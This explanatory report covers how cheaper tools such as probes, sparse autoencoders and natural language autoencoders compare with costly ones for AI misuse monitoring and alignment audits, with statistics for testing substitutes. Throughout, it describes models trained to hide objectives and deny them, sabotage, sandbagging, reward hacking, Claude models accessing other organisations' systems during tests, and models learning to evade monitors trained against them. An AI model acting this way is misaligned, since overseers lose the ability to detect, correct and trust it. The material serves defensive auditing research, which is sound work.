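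The probe's accuracy depends heavily on how they trained it. It has to judge a reply while the model is still writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If a reply starts innocently and becomes dangerous halfway through, ordinary training pushes the probe to treat the innocent opening as suspicious too. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, then weighted the training error at each position t by:

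weight at t = exp(z at t) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

Here z is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2, so training concentrates on the most suspicious part of the exchange. If the exchange is harmless, training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in it. Leaving out the averaging, leaving out the weighting, and reading fewer layers each let more attacks through.

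### When the cheaper monitor was also better

When the team could name the harm and label examples of it, a linear probe usually cost less to run and was more accurate than a probe built on SAE latents. An operator who uses an SAE only to detect one named harm should therefore try a linear probe first. A probe also cost far less to run than a language model, but it was better at detecting only some kinds of attack. The strongest monitors ran a probe on all traffic and a language model on the small share that the probe scored as suspicious or uncertain.

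In each case, getting suitable labels for the probe took more work than training it. Google's cybersecurity experts labelled both attacks and harmless requests that resembled attacks. Without those harmless examples, a probe might learn to flag anything about cybersecurity. Smith and colleagues needed only about 4,000 training prompts, but they had to remove the punctuation clue and others like it before they could trust the result.

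Anthropic avoided most of the human labelling. Cunningham and colleagues generated training exchanges from a written set of rules and had a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, estimate how likely each was to be harmful. They needed only about a quarter of this data, and yes-or-no labels from the generation process worked about as well as the classifier's estimates. A probe trained on another monitor's outputs may copy its mistakes, so a team training one still needs test examples labelled another way. For their tests, Cunningham and colleagues used real attacks and graded the replies separately.

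Labels from a text-reading monitor also leave out misbehaviour that never shows in the text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem for reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task by cheating. The researchers wrote two contrasting sets of simple code examples and took the difference between their average activations to get a direction associated with cheating. Probes for this signal caught cases that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed.

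Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. False alarms are also less of a problem than usual in Goodfire's setting, because reward hacking is so common there. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of runs by leading open models on three widely used benchmarks, whereas a monitor for weapons or cyberattacks may have to find a few harmful exchanges among a million.

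## Replacing a costly tool in a model audit

A team can test a cheaper monitor on labelled examples of the harm it must catch, but an auditor has no such test set because nobody has identified the flaw yet. When a cheaper tool finds nothing, either the model has no flaw or the tool missed one. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how often the tool finds flaws that exist.

### How much a clean result is worth

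Suppose an auditor puts the chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw at p, and the audit would find such a flaw with probability r. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing:

probability of a flaw = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If p, the probability that the model has a flaw, is 10% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to 1.1% when the audit finds 90% of flaws, to 5.3% when it finds half, and only to 8.8% when it finds 13%. The remaining risk differs by up to a factor of eight, even though all three audits found nothing.

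Researchers estimate r by running the audit on model organisms, ideally mixed with clean models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit this way. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Three models are too few to measure r well, since an audit that caught such saboteurs only 37% of the time would still catch all three about once in 20 tries. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so r is probably lower for a model that hides its flaw.

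### The 2025 game and its automated players

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams found the flaw, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, which score a model's replies during training. Its developers first trained it on text that included invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The fictional study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed chocolate in every recipe still had to work out what all the odd behaviours had in common.

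Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

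If an audit has a 13% chance of success, four independent attempts have a 43% chance of at least one success, so repeating a weak audit can help a good deal. But someone has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and repetition doesn't help if every attempt misses the same thing.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same flawed model to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The two halves of an NLA, both copies of the model under study, work as follows:

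1. The activation verbaliser takes one activation, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a token, and writes a description of it.
2. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a vector. It keeps just the layers up to the one that the activation came from.
3. Training compares this vector with the original activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller squared error.

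The squared error is the same kind of reconstruction error that SAE training uses, but here the activation is reconstructed from a few hundred words of text instead of a list of latent strengths.

Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts of the NLAs on summaries by another Claude model. After this training, the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60–80%.

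The squared error could in principle be low even if the descriptions were false or unreadable, because the two parts could develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Win rates with and without training data

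The auditor in this test was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the 2025 game. The agent could talk to the flawed model, and in some conditions it could also use an SAE, an NLA or a search of the model's training data. The researchers trained the SAE and the NLA on generic text without the invented Oxford documents.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports. A report counted as a success if it established that the flawed model had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, but not if it only listed odd behaviours. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted Claude's grading instructions until its grades matched theirs, and then used the same instructions for every run.

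Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the win rates for auditors without training data. The other entries are the study's comparisons between conditions.

| Training data the auditor could search | Without an SAE or NLA | Effect of the SAE | Effect of the NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | No reliable gain | 12–15% |
| Pretraining text only | Search worked well | No reliable gain | No gain |
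| Pretraining text and later training data | Worse than with pretraining text only | No reliable gain | Higher win rate |

Replacing the NLA with the SAE would cut the success rate of an auditor with no training data from about one audit in seven to fewer than one in 30. An auditor who could search the pretraining text would lose nothing by giving up both tools. In that condition, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the NLA was more of a distraction than a help.

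Giving the agent more data made it less successful. It seemed to assume that flaws come from the later stages of training, so it searched there and overlooked the pretraining text. Telling the agent to search both would cost almost nothing, so a team should try that before paying for another interpretability tool.

Even the better win rate is low. If a model has a 10% chance of a flaw before the audit, a clean result lowers that chance to 8.6% for an audit with a 15% win rate and to 9.7% for one with a 3% win rate. The difference matters more over many attempts. If attempts were independent, ten at a 13% win rate would include at least one win 75% of the time, compared with 26% at a 3% win rate.

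The researchers also knew which layer to examine. They trained the SAE and the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the model's individual preferences but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown flaw would have to guess the layer or train several NLAs. Knowing the layer doesn't explain why the NLA beat the SAE, since both were trained on the same one, but it makes 12–15% look optimistic for a real audit.

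### What the tools had learned from

Bricken and colleagues' agents could solve the game with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The generic SAE in the 2026 study had the same weakness. It had latents for some individual preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented reward-model bias.

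The two studies used different auditors, so their win rates aren't comparable, but in both, whether SAEs helped depended on training data. An SAE may have no latent for a concept that is rare in its training text, or for one that the model has pieced together from many documents.

The NLA never trained on the Oxford documents either, but its descriptions sometimes named the study. It started as a copy of the flawed model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the study, and training seems to have taught it to put that knowledge into words. An SAE learns its dictionary from activations and has no comparable source of knowledge.

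A team that reuses an NLA from an earlier version of a model could lose this advantage, because the earlier weights might not contain the new flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs transferred well between fine-tuned versions, but they didn't study this carefully. An NLA's description can also sound plausible while omitting what changed.

Before treating a clean result from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as evidence, the team should find out which text the SAE was trained on. If that text has gaps, retraining the SAE on the model's own data could fill them, but a team that has the data can also search it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that an SAE trained on the incriminating documents is little more than a complicated way of searching them.

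### Why reconstruction scores can't choose between them

An explained variance of 60–80% would be unremarkable for an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B that explained 85% of the variance. A team that ranked tools by explained variance could easily have rejected the only one that helped an auditor who had no training data.

The SAE and NLA reconstruction scores aren't directly comparable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescaled every activation to length 1 before measuring the error, and rescaling can change explained variance a great deal when a few activations are enormous. Even if the activations were prepared identically, the scores wouldn't settle which tool to use. An SAE might reconstruct an activation accurately from latents for recipes, chocolate and polite replies, while an NLA's description reconstructs it less well but includes the phrase "reward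 model biases", which is far more useful to an auditor.

Even among NLAs, reconstruction isn't a reliable measure of how good the descriptions are. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some verbalisers degenerated into garbled text even as their explained variance rose. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained information that the researchers knew to be present. The three models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison. Within one normal training run, descriptions generally became more informative as explained variance rose, so the score is useful for tracking that progress.

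### False details and the cost of reading

NLA descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

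An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but needs separate evidence for a claim about what the model was planning. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, its NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. Guided by these descriptions, the researchers searched the training data and confirmed the cause when they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

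SAEs have less room to introduce false details because each latent's strength comes from a simple calculation on the activation. The descriptions of latents can still be wrong or too broad, but a tester can check them by running the latents on new passages.

NLAs also take much more compute than SAEs. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised explained variance from 38% to 71%. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, and real audits often involve longer ones.

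Auditors therefore read only a sample of activations, which is another way they can miss something. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test, the researchers used the NLA to describe activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs of this in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But in an evaluation that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected the suspicion less often than the model stated it, because the statements took up a small part of long replies and the sample usually missed them. An auditor who read the replies would have caught these cases at much lower cost.

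### AuditBench

A tool that succeeds in one auditing game may only be good at finding that game's type of flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test tools on 56 flawed models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, including constant flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it and by training on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder version trained each model on transcripts with its confessions removed, and the stronger version also penalised the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts without training against confessing,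 and on about 2% after the stronger version.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and it had one extra tool in every condition except the baseline. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier than a real audit, where someone has to decide which suspicions to act on. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted flaw, so the success rates don't measure how often a tool leads auditors to report a flaw in a model without one.

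| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of a reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model finish. These tools were no better than ordinary chat when the agent wrote its own prompts, but much better when a second language model wrote and ran a varied set of prompts.

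The benefit of reading activations depended on how the researchers had trained the flawed models. The next table compares ordinary chat with the average of five tools that read or change activations, including an SAE.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from activation tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
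| Conversations | Milder | About the same |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Text completion with automatic prompts succeeded on 87% and 83% of attempts in the two groups of models that learned from documents, probably because it leads them to reproduce the kind of text they learned from. For models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 attempts per tool in that group, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

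Nobody knows whether a real flaw would resemble those that models learn from documents or those they learn from examples. A team that tested a substitute tool only on models trained on documents could conclude that it works well, then miss a flaw that a model had learned from examples.

SAEs gave little benefit in any of the four groups, although they helped considerably with one model. The agent found that model's scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, where it asked about AI policy because of latents for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with automatically prompted text completion and in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, so an auditor with either tool wouldn't have needed the SAE.

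### When the auditor doesn't use the evidence

Some tools produced good clues that didn't lead to a successful audit. One model cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. One of its SAE latents represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was closely related to the flaw. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check for the cheating.

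Other tools distracted the agent from methods that were working. With chat alone, it found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. With Petri's transcripts, it found the same behaviour in only 37, because it questioned the model much less and often pursued ideas from the transcripts. The transcripts did help it notice when models deferred to users' mistakes, which it found in 41 attempts instead of 17. Steering towards honesty hurt the audits, because the steered models often falsely reported faults and the agent investigated those instead.

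In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Checking whether a tool's output contains a relevant clue costs much less than running whole audits, and the researchers did this while designing their tools. But the check can't show whether an auditor will notice the clue among hundreds of irrelevant readings. A team comparing a substitute with its reference tool therefore has to run complete audits with both, using the people or agents who will do the real audits.

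Haiku 4.5 is a small model, far from the strongest available in December 2026. A more capable auditor might get more from an SAE's output. But it would probably also write better prompts, so the SAE's advantage over chat wouldn't necessarily grow.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed instead of searching the whole model. Anthropic compares this to using a diff tool, which lets a programmer review the 50 lines that changed in a million-line program. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI in which researchers ran an SAE on a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning and selected the latents whose activity differed most.

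In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap made the comparison without an SAE by matching each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tried this on three kinds of model organism: models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger appears; models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow task; and models that picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and the researchers also developed methods for finding them from the model's weights.

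They also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An auditor who only questioned these models might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, so reading the neurons can reveal something that questioning does not.

These methods probably look better on model organisms than they would on an ordinary model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can detect the bias and identify the subject. In a model organism, the planted flaw is usually the main thing fine-tuning changed. In a commercial model, a flaw might develop gradually alongside thousands of intended changes,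 or already be present in the "clean" version, in which case comparing the two versions can't reveal it.

For a small fine-tuning run, comparing neurons is still a good substitute to try before training an SAE, because it takes few resources and addresses the auditor's question. A team that has already trained an SAE on suitable text can also compare the SAE's latents.

### Are SAEs better for discovery than for detection?

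Linear probes usually beat SAEs at detecting a named harm, so defenders of SAEs often argue that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Probes can't help with this, because nobody can label examples of an unknown flaw.

SAEs have led to some discoveries. Smith and colleagues noticed the misleading question marks in their training data by looking at SAE latents, and latents for AI governance led AuditBench's agent to the right subject. SAEs also helped in the hidden-objective game when the SAEs' training data included the relevant documents.

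But the argument relies on comparing SAEs with probes, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't choose a probe, because probes need labels. The alternatives that don't need labels are talking to the model, searching its data, describing its activations in words and reading its neurons. SAEs added little or nothing to ordinary chat in AuditBench, and they didn't reliably help in any condition of the NLA study. There is also less reason now to think that SAEs offer a uniquely compact list, since Arora and colleagues found that a model's neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

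SAEs may well be better at discovery than at detection but still not be worth their cost in an audit. An SAE is most worth using when the team already has one, knows that its training text covered the relevant material, and can narrow the list of features to examine, for example by comparing two versions of a model.

### Conversation and data search as the baseline

An auditing tool should get credit only for finding flaws that an auditor would miss by talking to the model or searching its training data. By that standard, many expensive tools add little. AuditBench's agent found more than a third of the planted behaviours through chat alone, and better prompts raised its success rate far more than access to activations did. In the NLA study, a text search of the right data made both interpretability tools unnecessary.

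A team can use the costly tool much less by improving its prompts and data search first, then running the tool only on the transcripts that remain unexplained. This selection also suits an NLA, which is too slow to run on every transcript.

The baseline of conversing with a model and searching its available data fails when neither reveals the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Data search also fails if the auditor works outside the company and can't see the data, or if no particular document caused the flaw. A cheaper tool meant for these conditions has to be tested on models that hide their flaws well, because an auditor doesn't need the tool for models that reveal their flaws in conversation.

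## Setting a tolerance and testing a replacement against it

A cheaper tool rarely performs exactly as well as the one it replaces, so a team has to set a tolerance, which is the largest loss of performance it will accept. The team should set the tolerance before running the test, because afterwards it is tempting to call whatever loss the test found acceptable.

### Safety arguments without a numerical standard

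A team will usually have to set its own tolerance, because there may be no ready-made one to adopt. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. AI companies also don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate has a numerical pass mark for SAEs, but it is far too lenient for a safety decision.

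Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a large developer argues that its models are safe enough without such a number. One part of it covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model secretly sabotaging safety research. The main claims use words like "unlikely" and "very unlikely". According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, Anthropic divides the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

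risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

An audit provides evidence about the first factor, while live monitoring mainly reduces the third.

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to secretly get around its checks. Many of the later claims depend on this, because finding no misbehaviour is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden it. The evidence comes from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing out their steps and at disguising their actions.

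A model that recognised these tests could have done badly on purpose. thezvi says evidence from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) gives some reassurance about this. Interpretability therefore supports the argument by making the behavioural tests more credible. Anthropic still lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If Anthropic replaced its NLAs with a cheaper tool, it would need to know how much worse the new tool was at detecting when a model recognises a test.

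METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

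That criticism applies to the whole argument, not specifically to the interpretability evidence. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, a monitor with some gaps may be acceptable. The same gaps become more dangerous as models improve, so a tolerance that suits one model may be too loose for the next.

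### A procedure for accepting a substitute

The procedure below, which is not an established standard, combines lessons from the research on SAEs, monitors and audits with non-inferiority testing. Medical researchers use non-inferiority testing to decide whether a cheaper or gentler treatment can replace the usual one.

1. Name the decision that the tool informs, and estimate the cost of a miss.
2. Choose a false-positive rate that the team can afford, and fix the largest acceptable loss of recall at that rate.
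3. Collect labelled harmful cases, including rare harms and cases unlike the data used to build the tools.
4. Freeze both tools and their thresholds, then run them on the same cases, along with a deliberately bad tool as a control.
5. Accept the substitute only if the test rules out a loss of recall as large as the tolerance.
6. Read the cases on which the tools disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree.
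7. Write down which changes will require a new test.
8. After the switch, keep running the reference tool on a random sample.

The tolerance applies to recall because an SAE can explain 99.9% of the variance and still lose the one direction a monitor needs. Benchmark scores are a poor alternative when the tools are similar. On several of the tests Chanin audited, a different one of the same four SAE designs scored highest in each of three training runs.

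Two monitors' recall can be compared only at the same false-positive rate, since any monitor can catch more harm by flagging more exchanges. Setting that rate accurately takes a lot of harmless data. At a true rate of 0.1%, a monitor would average 10 false alarms in 10,000 harmless exchanges, but chance could produce from 4 to 17. In 100,000 exchanges, the number would usually fall between 80 and 120. If only ten exchanges in a million are harmful, the team can use unlabelled traffic to set the rate, because nearly all of the roughly 1,000 flags per million will be false alarms.

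### Choosing the tolerance

When a team can put a price on a miss, it can calculate the loss of recall at which the substitute stops being worthwhile:

break-even loss = daily saving / (harmful exchanges per day × average cost of a miss)

Suppose the substitute saves $2,000 a day, the service receives 100 harmful exchanges a day, and a miss does $5,000 of harm on average. The break-even loss of recall is 2,000 / (100 × 5,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. If recall falls by more than that, the extra harm costs more than the substitute saves.

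Nobody can sensibly put a dollar value on a harm like helping someone build a nerve agent, so for such harms the team can start from the number of extra misses it would be prepared to defend. If there are 100 harmful exchanges a day, a tolerance of two percentage points allows two extra misses a day, or 730 a year. The same tolerance allows 73 a year if there are ten harmful exchanges a day.

Medical researchers often also consider how much of the usual treatment's advantage over a placebo the new treatment must keep. A team can make the same check with a very cheap tool, such as a keyword filter, in place of the placebo. Suppose the reference tool catches 90% of harmful cases and the replacement catches 88%. If the filter catches 60%, the replacement loses a fifteenth of the reference tool's advantage over the filter. If the filter catches 86%, the replacement loses half of that advantage.

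### Working through a non-inferiority test

An ordinary significance test assumes that two tools are equally good and measures the evidence that they differ. With few cases, the result is often not significant even if the substitute is much worse. Suppose that in 100 harmful cases, the reference tool catches six that the substitute misses, and the substitute catches two that the reference tool misses. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.29), but the true loss of recall could plausibly be as high as 8.6 percentage points.

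A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the substitute's loss is at least as large as the tolerance. The team accepts the substitute only if the results are strong enough to reject this. Let b be the share of harmful cases that only the reference tool catches, c the share that only the substitute catches, and n the number of harmful cases. Then:

loss of recall = b − c

standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

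upper limit = loss of recall + 1.645 × standard error

The substitute passes if the upper limit is below the tolerance. With 1.645, a substitute whose true loss equals the tolerance has about a 5% chance of passing.

Here is an invented result for 930 harmful cases:

| | Substitute catches | Substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference tool catches | 809 | 30 |
| Reference tool misses | 26 | 65 |

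The reference tool's recall is 90.2% and the substitute's is 89.8%. The loss is 4/930, or 0.43 points, with a standard error of 0.80 points. The upper limit on the loss is therefore 0.43 + 1.32 = 1.75 points, so the substitute passes if the tolerance is two points.

Suppose the tools disagree on the same number of cases, but the reference tool alone catches 36 and the substitute alone catches 20. The measured loss is 1.72 points, which is below the tolerance, but the upper limit is 3.0 points, so the substitute fails. Its true loss may be less than two points, but the test can't rule out a larger one. The team can collect more cases or keep the reference tool.

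### How many harmful cases the test needs

If the two tools truly have the same recall, the number of harmful cases needed is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (b + c) / tolerance²

The 0.842 gives an equally good substitute an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. If the tools disagree on 6% of harmful cases, a two-point tolerance requires 6.18 × 0.06 / 0.02², or about 930 cases. Halving the tolerance to one point requires four times as many, about 3,700.

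| Tolerance | Tools disagree on 2% | Tools disagree on 6% | Tools disagree on 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 310 | 930 | 1,850 |
| 1 point | 1,240 | 3,700 | 7,400 |
| 0.4 points | 7,700 | 23,200 | 46,400 |

Testing the substitute against the earlier break-even loss of 0.4 points would take about 23,000 harmful cases, more than most teams could collect and label. A team without that many cases can't show that the substitute is good enough, even if it is. It could instead use the substitute as an extra check, or look for another one that disagrees with the reference tool less often.

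The team also needs many more cases if the substitute is slightly worse than the original tool. With a tolerance of two points, a true loss of one point raises the number from about 930 to about 3,700. If the substitute is one point better, about 410 are enough.

Testing both tools on the same cases requires much less labelling than testing each on a separate set. With separate sets, a two-point tolerance would require about 2,800 cases per tool if both had 90% recall. The formulas are approximations, so an exact method is better when the tools disagree on only a few cases.

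### What zero misses can show

A tool that catches every case in a test can still have a substantial miss rate. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the answer is close to 3/n.

| Cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
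|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A replacement that catches all 300 cases could therefore still miss about 1% of harmful exchanges. In a service with 100 harmful exchanges a day, that would be about one miss a day.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search with only four known cases to test it on. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. An AI agent that helped select the transcripts had overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic scanned that set in August and found a fourth incident.

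Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and forwarded 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

A scan that misses half of all such incidents would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. The evidence is even weaker because all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the transcripts may have had a lot in common. Anthropic could learn more about the scan's recall by adding several hundred varied, realistic incidents to the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

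The same problem arises when a team expands a small test set by rewriting its cases. Paraphrasing 30 attacks ten times each produces 300 prompts, but if a monitor catches either every version of an attack or none, they provide no more evidence than the original 30. Zero misses would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 9.5%.

### Choosing the test cases

A test set can be so easy that a bad tool passes. Drug trials have the same problem when patients would have recovered without treatment, because a useless drug can then look as good as an effective one. The team can check for this by running a control on the same test set, which could be an SAE with random weights when testing an SAE, or a keyword filter when testing a probe. If the control also comes within the tolerance, the team needs harder cases.

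The team should report results for rare harms separately. If five of the 930 harmful cases are about nerve agents, the substitute could miss all five and still pass, as long as the two tools caught equal numbers of the rest. The team should collect many more cases of the most serious harms than ordinary traffic contains, and set a separate tolerance for each of those harms.

Requiring a pass on every harm makes the test harder to pass. Suppose there are five harms with 930 cases each. An equally good substitute has an 80% chance of passing on each harm, but only a 33% chance of passing on all five if the results are independent. Raising the chance of passing on all five to 80% takes about 1,700 cases per harm.

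The test set also has to include conditions where the tool might fail, such as other languages, new jailbreaks and long transcripts. Google's simplest linear probe missed far more long attacks than short ones, so its average miss rate depended almost entirely on the share of long attacks in the test.

The same can happen with a smaller gap. Suppose a substitute loses 0.5 points of recall on short attacks and 20 points on long ones. If 5% of the test cases are long, the average loss is about 1.5 points. If attackers learn of the weakness and make half of their attacks long, the loss rises to more than 10 points. A confidence limit doesn't account for this change because it covers only the random variation in drawing cases from the same source.

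Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely. Ten substitutes whose true losses all equal the tolerance would each have a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. A team that wants to compare many candidates should choose one using separate data, fix its threshold, and run it on the final test set once.

### When the reference tool is wrong

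Using the reference tool's verdicts as labels saves work, but it rewards a substitute for copying the reference tool's mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful cases and the reference tool catches 900. A team compares two substitutes:

| | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|
| Catches, of the 900 that the reference tool catches | 880 | 870 |
| Catches, of the 100 that the reference tool misses | 0 | 60 |
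| Recall, using the reference tool's verdicts as labels | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| True recall | 88% | 93% |

Substitute B is better than both the reference tool and Substitute A, but the team would choose A.

The team needs labels that come from neither tool. People can review the cases on which the tools disagree, without knowing which tool flagged which case. They should also look for patterns in the misses, because 30 unrelated misses are less worrying than 30 about the same weapon. Reviewing only disagreements would leave out harmful cases that both tools miss, so the team should also review a sample of cases that neither tool flagged, or add cases it knows are harmful.

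When a cheap tool and an expensive one explain a model's behaviour differently, auditors often can't settle the disagreement by reading the transcript, because they want to know what the model was thinking when it wrote the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLAs' findings with other interpretability techniques and by changing the prompts. A team could check the two tools' explanations the same way.

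A tolerance relative to a poor reference tool offers little protection. If the reference tool catches 60% of harmful cases, a substitute within two points of it could miss 42%. The team should therefore also set a minimum recall. The minimum also limits the gradual decline that repeated replacements can cause, which medical researchers call biocreep. If a team replaces its monitor five times and each new one is two points worse than the last, it loses ten points of recall without exceeding its tolerance.

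### Training a model against its monitor

A fair test can stop being valid if developers use the monitor to train the model. Suppose a model cheats in 1,000 training tasks and a monitor catches 950 of them. If training penalises the cheating that the monitor flags, the model may stop cheating in those ways and continue in the other 50 cases. The monitor's recall would then fall from 95% in the test to zero. The model might also replace some of the old cheating with kinds that the monitor can't detect, which would raise the number of undetected cases above 50.

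The developer would see alerts fall to zero and might conclude that training had fixed the problem. Cotra similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

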